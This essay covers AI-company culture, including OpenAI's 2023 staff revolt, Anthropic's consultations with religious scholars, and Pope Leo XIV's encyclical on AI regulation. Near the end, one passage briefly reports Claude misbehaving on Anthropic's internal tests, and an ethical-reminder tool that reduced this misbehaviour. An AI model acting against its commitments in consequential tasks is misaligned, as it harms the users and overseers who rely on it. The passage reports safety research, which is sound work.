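AI companies have asked for sacrifices of this kind. Vendrov says that an Anthropic recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares in the company to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Such a pledge is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who already meant to give the money away than for someone who came to get rich. OpenAI's early pay cuts would have had a similar effect.

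High salaries attract applicants who don't share a company's mission, and asking about their beliefs is a poor way to screen them out. 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that Amodei's ideas feature prominently in Anthropic's job interviews and that the company offers staff high salaries along with a vision of saving humanity. An applicant who only wants the salary can read Amodei's essays in a weekend and give the right answers. Applicants who admit their doubts may do worse, although a company that thinks its product could be catastrophic needs some doubters on staff.

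### The attempt to remove Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted Altman back and the remaining directors gone. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The company reinstated Altman late on Tuesday.

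When most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, their action looked like devotion. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that some signers held work visas that they could lose if they had to quit. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) describes several employees posting the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

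The signers also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal was in its final stages when the board fired Altman. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without him. The deal resumed when he returned, and *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, or conceivably more. If employees had sold all of a $1 billion total, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though other shareholders could also sell and some employees surely owned far more than others. Gulf News later reported that the company had completed the sale at the same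 valuation.

Devotion and money both gave employees a reason to sign, and the 97 per cent signing rate doesn't show which mattered more. The visa risk is weaker evidence of devotion than it first appears, because employees who never expected to leave were not risking much. Wccftech, relaying Business Insider, reports that current and former employees called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff and that some people felt pressure to sign. About 500 people signed at first, and the pressure grew as more signed, because anyone missing from the list would stand out if Altman came back. OpenAI's investors also wanted him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and they had an obvious financial reason.

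But the share sale cannot explain every signature. Only 23 of the 770 employees did not sign. If 100 employees had been too new to have shares to sell, at least 77 of them must have signed anyway. They may have been loyal to Altman, worried about their jobs, or unwilling to go against their colleagues. Comparing signing rates between staff with large holdings and staff with none would help, but no one has published such a comparison.

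The letter also complicates the idea that the staff were devoted to the mission. Its signers complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with that mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes one signer, the research scientist Noam Brown, who wrote that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success. Employees may have thought a company led by Altman was still the best way to benefit humanity, but their demands were about who would lead OpenAI, which a shared mission had not settled.

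### How charisma becomes routine

Weber thought charismatic authority could not last in its pure form. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he explained that followers who have left ordinary life for a leader eventually want regular incomes and secure positions. When the leader dies or leaves, the group may look for a successor with similar gifts, accept the leader's own choice, or let the position pass to a relative. It may also believe that the gift belongs to an office. Catholics, for example, accept that a priest can give valid sacraments even if he is a bad man. Over time, salaries and rules replace gifts and inspiration. Weber called this whole process the routinisation of charisma.

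In these terms, OpenAI's board tried to treat Altman's authority as an office it could give to someone else. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She held the job for less than a weekend and then signed the letter. Staff and investors evidently attached their loyalty, or their expectations of profit, to Altman himself.

Anthropic has gone further towards routine in one respect. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity" and has become a $1 trillion public company. It has also fallen out with parts of the safety movement that helped to create it, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Shareholders now expect returns. When an early employee pledged two-thirds of their equity, the start-up's stock had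 an uncertain value, but the pledge may now cover a fortune. Weber would expect more arguments over money at this stage, but he would not call the shift to routine complete, because Amodei still guides the staff through essays and long memos, and no successor has yet tested whether the staff would listen to anyone else.

### Sincere belief and ordinary ambition

Hao at first thought talk of AI utopia and AI doom was rhetoric that helped companies gain power. She changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. She told Big Think that even people who had made up myths about AI seemed to have become "fervent believers". Her account is good evidence that at least some of this talk is sincere, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are correct.

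Hao also told Democracy Now! that belief in AGI is quasi-religious because there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build it. The argument was stronger when OpenAI began. Models now do much of the work of programming, so the early believers were better judges of the technology than many of the scientists who looked down on them.

Her criticism of what believers expect after AGI arrives is stronger. One researcher told her that "Everything becomes perfect." She asked how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but suggested that it could create trillions of dollars to hand out in cash. She asked which institutions would distribute the money, and found the reasoning incoherent. Even if the researcher had good evidence that machines will become very capable, that wouldn't show that their owners will share the proceeds.

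Strong talk of a mission is also common at companies outside AI. Altman's post was about founders in general, and Hao agrees that many Silicon Valley companies encourage staff to believe in a mission. She says that OpenAI "took it to a different level", but she does not measure the difference, which would require comparing OpenAI with companies that grew as fast and paid as well. AI companies differ from others in the size of the stakes they can claim. A company that makes payroll software can't plausibly tell its engineers that humanity's survival depends on beating a competitor. Engineers who believe this about their own company have a reason to excuse secrecy, haste and almost anything else that helps it win.

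### Enchanted determinism

Awe may also protect a company from outsiders' questions. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) study how people talk about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which uses layered networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Weber had described the modern world as disenchanted, meaning people think they could in principle master everything by calculation, without mysterious forces. Deep learning is calculation, but its own experts call it magic because they cannot fully explain why it works so well. Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents such systems as both beyond present scientific understanding and able to detect the truth about people.

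Claiming both that a system is accurate and that nobody knows how it works helps its makers deflect criticism. They can cite its accuracy when a critic doubts a result, and say that nobody knows when the critic asks how the system reached it. Neither answer addresses the people who chose the data and decided what the system was for.

One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The network was right for 81 per cent of the men and 71 per cent of the women, while human judges scored 61 and 54 per cent. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. But they had used only white faces from one website, and compared the network with only one group of people recruited online. Campolo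 and Crawford argue that the focus on accuracy drew attention away from these limits, and from whether anyone should build such a tool when some countries outlaw homosexuality. Wang and Kosinski defended the work as a warning, because governments and companies already seemed to be using similar tools.

Later writers have put more emphasis on motive. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) use the term for claims of magic that help developers avoid legal or moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford's argument does not require an intent to deceive, since an engineer who is sincerely amazed by a model can discourage questions as effectively as a marketing department can.

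Campolo and Crawford interpret what people wrote and said, but they do not test whether audiences ask fewer questions after hearing it. Some of their quotations suggest that talk of magic can have the opposite effect. The Google researcher François Chollet complained of "folklore and magic spells" in his field, and his colleague Ali Rahimi compared it to alchemy. Both were criticising researchers for relying on methods they did not understand. An admission that nobody can explain a system is also a good reason to examine it more closely, as regulators would if a drug company could not explain a side effect. Regulators could begin by asking where the company got its data and who has to pay when the system is wrong, since neither question requires a theory of deep learning.

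## Companies that consult religious leaders

Several AI companies have asked priests, rabbis and theologians for their views, often at private meetings. Good advice could improve the product. Being seen with respected religious figures could also give a company legitimacy.

### From the Rome Call to the Vatican stage

Vatican officials have talked with AI developers for about ten years. *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?* (Roewe, 2026) describes conferences and private meetings with companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google. The private meetings are called the Minerva Dialogues, after the Roman church where Galileo stood trial.

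In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works on medical and technological ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its signatories promise to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM signed at the start, and Cisco joined later. Anthropic has not signed. The pledge is voluntary, and nobody inspects signatories or penalizes them for breaking it, so a company risks little by signing.

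Anthropic approached religious thinkers directly instead. Elizabeth Dias reported in the New York Times that Olah began reaching out in the autumn of 2025; her article also appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). One person he contacted was Brendan McGuire, a priest in Los Altos, California, and former Silicon Valley executive. McGuire recalled in an interview, quoted in The Good Newsroom's *What Is Anthropic?*, that Anthropic's staff "basically were asking for direct help from the Vatican" because the industry was moving so fast. According to Roewe, McGuire, the Santa Clara ethicist Brian Patrick Green and Bishop Paul Tighe all contributed to Claude's constitution. Tighe also co-wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican note that denies that AI can think.

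On 30 and 31 March 2026, fifteen Christian scholars met at least four Anthropic employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. The group discussed how Anthropic trains Claude, which moral ideas the company writes into the model, and whether Claude could be a "child of God". Staff also told the scholars about messages in which Claude seemed to despair after failing at a task, such as "I am broken. I cannot fix this." The staff thought abuse from users could lead to such responses, and Cootsona writes that the abuse visibly pained them.

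Another meeting, in late April, brought together Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, among others, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, held in New York that spring. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, the organiser was the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking. Joanna Shields, a leading partner in the project and a former Google and Facebook executive, wants it to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Agreement may take time because religious communities "see priorities differently", according to Rabbi Diana Gerson,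 who attended.

On 19 May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) announced that the company had held talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Six days later Olah spoke at the Vatican launch of Leo XIV's encyclical. Hale reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny had first invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined.

Olah asked the Church for help with three questions. The first was how the gains can reach poor countries if AI replaces human labour on a very large scale, when a few rich countries control the technology. The second was what a good life would look like for people and families surrounded by AI. The third was what AI models are, given the unsettling things his team keeps finding inside them. He then asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing."

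### The New York Times investigation

For her report, published on 29 September 2026, Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had been involved in Anthropic's efforts. The company had brought in dozens of scholars from around the world, and many had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research. One evening in April, a company leader took a group to dinner at an expensive restaurant with a tasting menu. The guests also received small gifts, including a mug and an orange-bound copy of Claude's constitution, according to Hale's summary of the investigation.

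Dias found that Anthropic wanted to use the discussions to learn how to apply centuries of moral thought to its models and to raise the possibility that the models were conscious. The company's 19 May announcement explains the first purpose at length but does not mention consciousness.

Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, sat beside Olah at the April dinner. He realised that his hosts were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". Many of the people Dias interviewed arrived sceptical and left ready to take the question of machine consciousness seriously, and at least a few were won over. Some thought Anthropic was quite concerned with protecting Claude.

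The number of these scholars who changed their minds is poor evidence about whether Claude is conscious, even though it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing new evidence. They heard that evidence from the company that built the model, over long days with friendly and well-informed hosts. Anyone who had signed a nondisclosure agreement could not take the unpublished findings to an independent neuroscientist for a second opinion.

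Olah made the same case in Rome. After reading an advance copy of the encyclical, he proposed withdrawing from the launch. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes the Times as saying that he and his team then privately "lobbied the Pope's advisers" to take seriously the possibility that AI could be conscious. It was almost certainly too late to change the text, which kept Leo's denial that AI systems have experiences.

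This episode counts against the most cynical explanation of Anthropic's outreach, that the company only wanted to be seen with the pope. A company with that aim would hardly have considered giving up its place on the stage over a paragraph about machine consciousness. The episode also shows that Anthropic was trying to influence religious leaders as well as learn from them. That is legitimate, and lobbyists do it openly, but an audience that hears only about a company seeking advice will misunderstand the relationship.

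Anthropic did not answer Roewe's request for comment in May or an interview request from Scientific American, but Olah spoke to Dias. According to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which summarises the Times article, Olah decided to support the event despite disagreeing with the pope and felt a responsibility to voice his concerns.

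### What each side gives and gets

Anthropic gives its guests information they could not easily get elsewhere and the attention of people who can change the product. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended the March meeting, told Roewe that this was a crucial time for Catholics to understand the technology. The guests may also gain influence, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A theologian who improves how Claude answers a grieving person could reach more people than almost any preacher.

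For the Vatican, Olah's appearance supported Leo's argument that the AI industry needs outside pressure, because one of the industry's founders agreed with him in person. *The Vatican's Man Inside Anthropic* (2026) calls this first-hand verification of the pope's claim. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reported that no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument before on a platform of that scale.

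In return, Anthropic gets advice on a problem it doesn't know how to solve. Green thinks the company realised that its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". Anthropic also gains allies, which it needed in 2026.

In February Anthropic fell out with the Trump administration because the company opposed the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump cancelled its $200 million Pentagon contract and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which blocked federal agencies from working with it. Anthropic went to court, and fourteen Catholic theologians and scholars, including Green, submitted a brief in support, arguing that the company "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen". But Green also pointed out to Roewe that Anthropic had not ruled out autonomous weapons for good and had said only that the technology was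 not yet reliable enough.

Olah began contacting religious thinkers in the autumn, before Anthropic's relations with the White House collapsed the following February. The dates therefore don't support the idea that Anthropic turned to religion because it had lost the government's favour. The dispute did make religious allies more valuable to the company.

Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and confidentially submitted a draft of the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Dias wrote that it could be valued at $2 trillion by September. A reputation for conscience may help a company in that position reassure business customers and recruit staff.

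At least one investor who attended an Anthropic gathering in April took it as a good sign. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i who runs the investment firm LightPost Capital, wrote about the two days in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). She describes technologists and investors discussing human flourishing with rabbis and Buddhist teachers. For people investing in AI, she writes, the questions the labs are asking are "a signal about where the real opportunity (and challenge) lies". Nicholas already believed that technology needed spiritual wisdom, so the gathering may have confirmed her opinion more than it changed it. She doesn't say that she invested in Anthropic.

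### How the association works

A religious leader can add to a company's legitimacy without praising it. People who trust the pope and see an Anthropic founder beside him may infer that the pope has looked into the company and found it acceptable. Ricky Manalo, a Catholic priest who has taken part in meetings between AI companies and Catholic organisations, warned Roewe's readers against this inference, though many more people saw the photographs than read his warning. He thought the Vatican might have invited Olah for his work on how and why AI models produce their outputs.

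The inference may be partly correct. According to Hale, the Times reported that Vatican officials invited Anthropic because it appeared to be putting ethics first. If so, they did judge the company favourably, but that limited judgement did not cover whether Claude is safe or whether the company's shares are worth buying.

Five days after the launch, the op-ed *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) argued that governments should ask what they are missing if the Vatican and Silicon Valley both want AI regulated. It used the joint appearance to support regulation, which could cost Anthropic money. The argument would be stronger if the two sides had reached their view separately, but they had been talking for months, and a Vatican bishop had contributed to Claude's constitution. They also disagreed about whether a model could be conscious, and the private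 lobbying over that disagreement did not become public until September.

Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call, a list of principles that critics can quote against them. Anthropic shared a stage with the pope at the Vatican launch and did not have to sign anything. An appearance like this is more memorable than a signature, and it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

Associating with an AI company can also damage a scholar's reputation. After the Times investigation, the theologian David Decosimo complained on X that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max". Hale, who credits Olah with good faith, observed that many theologians earn little by Silicon Valley standards and that luxury hotels and fine dinners "can be intoxicating". If enough people come to believe that this treatment sways scholars, they will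 trust a scholar's praise for Anthropic less, even if it is honest.

### Sincere interest, publicity and distraction

Most participants who have spoken publicly found Anthropic's interest genuine. McGuire described people asking for help because they thought the industry was out of control. Sullivan, who had also talked with other technology companies, thought Anthropic engaged with religion more rigorously. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), she compares the atmosphere to a good college campus and calls the meetings "pretty nerdy", in a good way. Participants discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read.

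Green rejects the accusation of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to improve a company's image. He told Scientific American that the staff seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if they were not. He is probably right about the staff he met, because interest is hard to fake during a day and a half of theological discussion. But those staff may not control what the company does next. Green also said that people at the meeting he attended listened with great interest but were unsure what to do with what they heard.

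Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks the companies have mixed motives. "There's some aspect of PR to it," he told the Associated Press in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, but he also sees companies belatedly recognising a moral obligation, and an "earnest questioning" among some of their members. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Playing Both Sides of the AI Spirituality Debate* similarly calls Anthropic's work on AI welfare "part moral soul-searching, part marketing". Mixed motives are the most likely explanation, because many people at a company like this make thousands of decisions.

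Other critics object to the consultations regardless of the companies' motives. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, said, "At best it's a distraction." She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that none existed, and is now trying religion as a way to handle unclear cases. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that participants in the meetings assume companies will build these systems and discuss only how to make the result good. Baker wants people to question "whether we want to be building these things at all".

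Olah's speech gives some support to Baker's objection. He said that faith leaders shared one conviction with Anthropic, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". This leaves out anyone who thinks the technology should not come. Olah's three questions for the Church also assume that AI will spread. But religious leaders can raise Baker's question themselves, and accepting the invitation gives them a better chance of putting it to the people who build AI.

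Olah also made part of the sceptics' argument himself. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Olah, 2026), he says that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He lists the need to stay commercially viable and keep up with the best research, geopolitical pressure, and "pride and ambition". He says that sincere people feel these pressures too, so the world needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

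People tend to believe an admission that seems to hurt the speaker, so this one, though true, may have made Olah more persuasive. The standard it sets also applies to his advisers, who have incentives of their own. A scholar who enjoys meeting the builders of a powerful technology may soften a criticism to meet them again. Cootsona is candid about the attraction. He named his account after a song in *Hamilton* about wanting to be in the room where politicians make their deals, and he hopes to stay near such rooms. He also came away doubting that people make the decisions about AI in any single room.

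### Whose morality goes into the model

Companies that consult several religious traditions can get conflicting advice, though asking many seems fairer than asking one. In Cootsona's account, Anthropic's staff described an earlier discussion about how Claude should respond to users in such despair that they might harm themselves. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that God made them in his image and that repentance offers a way back from failure. A Buddhist thinker had said the problem was attachment, and that people have to remember they have no soul. Somebody then suggested training Claude to integrate both perspectives, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

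There is no compromise between having a soul and not having one. Claude could give Catholics the Catholic answer and Buddhists the Buddhist one, if it knew the user's religion. It could also keep to sensible advice that both would accept, such as staying with the person and finding them human help, but that advice would need little from either religion.

Sam Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, told Fauria that living traditions learn from one another slowly and "in an organic way". He fears that AI "just throws it all together" without making sense of any of it, or ends up favouring Western religions.

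Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises the more basic objection that companies trying to extract moral principles from religion assume a religion is a kind of rule book. That description fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which rely heavily on scripture, better than it fits traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. The historian of religion Tomoko Masuzawa adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not think of themselves as belonging to clearly bounded religions until European scholars arrived. Inviting one representative of each religion is therefore less neutral than it may look, because the list of religions came partly from those scholars.

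Anthropic has a partial answer to Keane. It says it wants "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms" and does not want to adopt any one tradition's worldview. Apart from their rules, religious communities know a lot about moral formation, the shaping of character through practice and guidance. But they form character in people who grow up among relatives, take part in rituals and live with the consequences of what they do. Olah was reportedly interested in how an imitation of the Catholic sacrament of confession might affect a model's understanding of itself. In the Catholic rite, a person who is sorry confesses to a priest who can absolve them in God's name. A model that reviews its mistakes would be doing only one part of this. Anthropic can test whether the technique works, and it might, but a good result would not show that the model had confessed.

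Paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* raises a different problem, a morality "determined by a few". Anthropic decides whom to invite, listens in private and then chooses what to use. Moving from one tradition to more than 15 gives it a wider range of advice, but the same people still decide. The many users who live with the result take no part in these meetings. A rabbi who attends has thought hard about ethics, but Claude's Jewish users didn't choose the rabbi to speak for them, and still less did users who have no religion. Users can read the constitution Anthropic publishes and can switch to another chatbot, but neither gives them a say in what the next version should value.

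### Checks that tell consultation from display

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives are sincere. She suggests asking whether their actions are ethical, keeping in mind the incentives their business model creates. The same approach works for consultations with religious leaders. An outsider can check whether the company publishes the advice it receives, records what it changed as a result, and leaves its advisers free to criticise it, and whether someone else pays them.

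Anthropic has published little of the advice it received. Its announcement does not list the traditions it consulted, and readers must rely on what the scholars have chosen to write about what they said. The March meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. The rule protects candour, and under it Anthropic could still publish a summary of the main recommendations, including those it rejected, without revealing its unpublished research.

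There is also little record of what changed. Several Catholics contributed to the constitution, but nobody has shown which sentences would be different without them. A dated list of revisions, with the reasons for each, would show this. The company suffered for refusing to give way to the Pentagon, so the refusal shows more about its values than any meeting could, but there is no evidence that religious advice led to it.

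The best-documented result is an experiment that Anthropic described in its May announcement. A discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to how people help each other behave well. A mentor, for example, can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to go against their own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments.

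Claude tended to call the tool just before taking an action with serious consequences, and it often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several of the company's internal tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that it does not yet know why Claude behaved better with the ethical reminder. The reminder's content may have helped, or Claude may have done better simply because it stopped to reflect. Researchers could test this by giving some copies of Claude a tool that returns only a neutral message, such as "Request received". Suppose that Claude misbehaves in 20 tasks out of 100 with no tool, in 9 with the neutral tool and in 8 with the ethical reminder. The pause would then account for 11 of the 12 tasks in which its behaviour improved, and the moral content for one. If Claude instead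 misbehaved in 19 tasks with the neutral tool, the moral content would account for 11 of the 12.

The announcement gives no figures and does not name the tests, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. Anthropic promises more results soon. The experiment still passes part of the check that most consultations fail, because Anthropic connects a particular conversation to a particular change and reports how the change performed. It is weaker evidence for the value of consulting clergy, because Anthropic credits the idea to scholars of neuroscience and character, and advisers outside religion, such as sports coaches, might have suggested it too.

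Funding is easier to check for some advisers than for others. Sullivan directs a $50.8 million project at Notre Dame to develop a faith-based ethics of AI. The Lilly Endowment, a charitable foundation, funds it, so she does not depend on an AI company for her work. (The foundation also helps pay for the Associated Press's religion coverage, including the article by Fauria that quotes her.) Dinners and gifts are small by comparison, but a company that wants people to trust its advisers could publish what it spends on them, as many drug companies must do for doctors.

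The nondisclosure agreements did not prevent all criticism. Twenty people talked to Dias, some of them about their unease, and Cootsona published his doubts. Anthropic can reasonably keep unpublished research secret, but the agreements also prevent advisers from warning the public about anything alarming they find in that research. The agreements would be easier to defend if they expired after a fixed time or made an exception for serious dangers.

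Leo XIV is in a stronger position than any of the scholars because he does not need Anthropic's money or invitations. At the launch, he thanked Olah by name for coming and presented an encyclical that contradicts what Olah's team had been asking his advisers to consider.

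## Religious bodies in the politics of AI

Leo XIV does not need the AI companies, but his teaching on AI will have the force of law only if legislators adopt it. A modern church cannot command a parliament, but it has moral authority and members who vote, run schools and hospitals, and sometimes hold office.

Religious bodies usually turn this standing into influence by publishing a statement of their moral views and presenting it in a way that gets attention. Clergy and lay people then take it to officials, who may quote it in support of a policy. Such a quotation alone does not show that the church changed anyone's mind. A legislator who quotes a pope may have been convinced by the argument, but may also represent many Catholics or want a long-held position to look less partisan.

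### The anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that 1891 encyclical on factory workers, Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists but also held that workers may form associations, that employers owe them a living wage, and that the state should protect them.

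Leo XIV's choice of this date implied that AI is a change on the scale of the factory and that the Church has dealt with such a change before. The comparison is also a reply to people who think a pope knows too little about computers to comment on AI, since Leo XIII didn't need to understand steam engines to object to starvation wages.

Schneider (2026) lists some of what followed *Rerum Novarum*, including credit unions, co-operatives and the work of an adviser to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic reform programme. The best-known American example is John A. Ryan, a priest and economist who argued for a legal minimum wage in 1906, drafted a social reform programme that American bishops issued in 1919, and later supported Roosevelt. Congress passed a national minimum wage in 1938. In the Basque Country, another priest started what became Mondragon, a large federation of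 worker-owned companies.

Leo XIII's encyclical was only one cause of the American minimum wage law, which came 47 years later. Unions and the Great Depression probably contributed more. Ryan's career suggests that such a text can influence law when somebody spends decades turning its principles into proposals a legislature can vote on.

There may not be that much time with AI. But McLellan (2026), the Vatican correspondent of the National Catholic Reporter, observes that Leo XIII wrote more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began, while Leo XIV is writing near the start of the change he describes. Leo XIV may therefore be early enough to affect how the AI industry develops, though he also has less evidence about which rules work.

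### What Leo asks governments to do

Pope Leo XIV wants robust regulation of AI, and he wants developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). He wrote this in an encyclical, which carries more weight for Catholics than *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note from two Vatican departments. His main political worry is concentrated power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "tends to amplify the power" of people who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups can use it to influence elections and steer the economy.

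Most of the policy is in paragraphs 102 to 110. Leo asks for accountability, which means somebody must answer for what an AI system does. If a hospital uses a model to decide who waits longest for surgery, a patient wrongly moved down the list needs a person who can explain and reverse the decision, and a court needs to know whether to blame the hospital or the software company. Leo also asks for legal frameworks, because voluntary promises leave the patient with no remedy if the company breaks them.

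He also supports adopting AI more slowly. Delay gives a school or hospital time to find mistakes while it can still go back to the old method, but it also makes patients wait for a good diagnostic tool that would have helped them. Whether to slow down therefore depends on the use. A government could reasonably hurry a cancer test while holding back software that advises judges on prison sentences.

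Leo's most original proposal extends the Catholic principle of the "universal destination of goods" to digital and informational resources. Catholics teach that God meant the earth's resources for everyone. Private ownership is legitimate on this view, but owners have duties to people who own nothing. Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, calls the extension one of the encyclical's most "intellectually striking moves". If a company trains a model on the medical records of millions of patients, Leo's principle gives those patients, and perhaps the public, a claim on the result.

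The principle does not specify what they should get. A government might require the company to sell the model cheaply to public hospitals, tax its profits, or keep the records in a public trust that other developers can use. Data is easier to share than land because a copy leaves the original intact, but privacy can make it harder to share, since patients may not want strangers reading their records. Risse quotes Leo's objection to decisions imposed "in an opaque and unilateral manner", which suggests that the patients should at least have a say.

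Leo's most quoted demand is to "disarm" AI. According to Tech Brew, he wants to free AI from a competitive mentality, in business as well as in war. Two companies might each prefer to test a new model for six more months, but neither waits because the other might release first. A law that makes both wait would leave neither at a disadvantage. Such a rule is harder to establish between rival countries, because no government stands above them and each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

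"Disarm" is an effective slogan but easy to misread. Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, responded to the encyclical by defending AI data centres as "positive for humanity". They may well be good for humanity and still be part of an arms race.

### From Rome to Capitol Hill

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, the National Catholic Reporter notes, and Anthropic's Christopher Olah was on the panel. The event got so much attention that, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's view, it overshadowed the document in some ways.

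Catholic institutions go on using a Church text for years, so its influence does not depend on its launch. Georgetown University, a Jesuit institution in Washington, describes how bishops' conferences, universities, schools, hospitals and social services apply an encyclical to their own work. Few lobbying groups have a comparable network of institutions.

The Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States moved fastest, sending congressional leaders a letter on 2 June, eight days after the encyclical's launch. The letter turned Leo's ideas into suggestions on inequality, defence, children and workers' rights. Chris Kellerman, the priest who wrote it, told the Jesuit magazine America that he wanted to give Congress something easier to use than the whole encyclical of more than 42,000 words. The Conference planned to follow up with methods that secular campaigners also use: meeting members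 of Congress and their staff, arranging for people from Jesuit institutions to meet their own representatives, and sending out alerts when a relevant bill came up.

American bishops were lobbying on AI almost a year before Leo's encyclical. On 9 June 2025, six committee chairmen of the US bishops' conference wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress with principles and policy recommendations on AI. The Tablet recommends that letter as the best guide to the bishops' approach, although the encyclical is more recent. The encyclical gave the bishops a more authoritative text to cite when lobbying.

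In August 2026, Leo himself also urged a gathering of Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI so that it serves the common good (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). The American ambassador to the Holy See said that Washington "welcomes" the Vatican's input on AI regulation, according to the National Catholic Register's *US 'Welcomes' Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch*.

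### Praise and objections

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, told NBC News that what he had read of the encyclical "sounds very profound". America (2026) reports that he had read "bits and pieces". McLellan adds that President Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany planned to take the encyclical on his summer holiday. In late August, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that it "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done".

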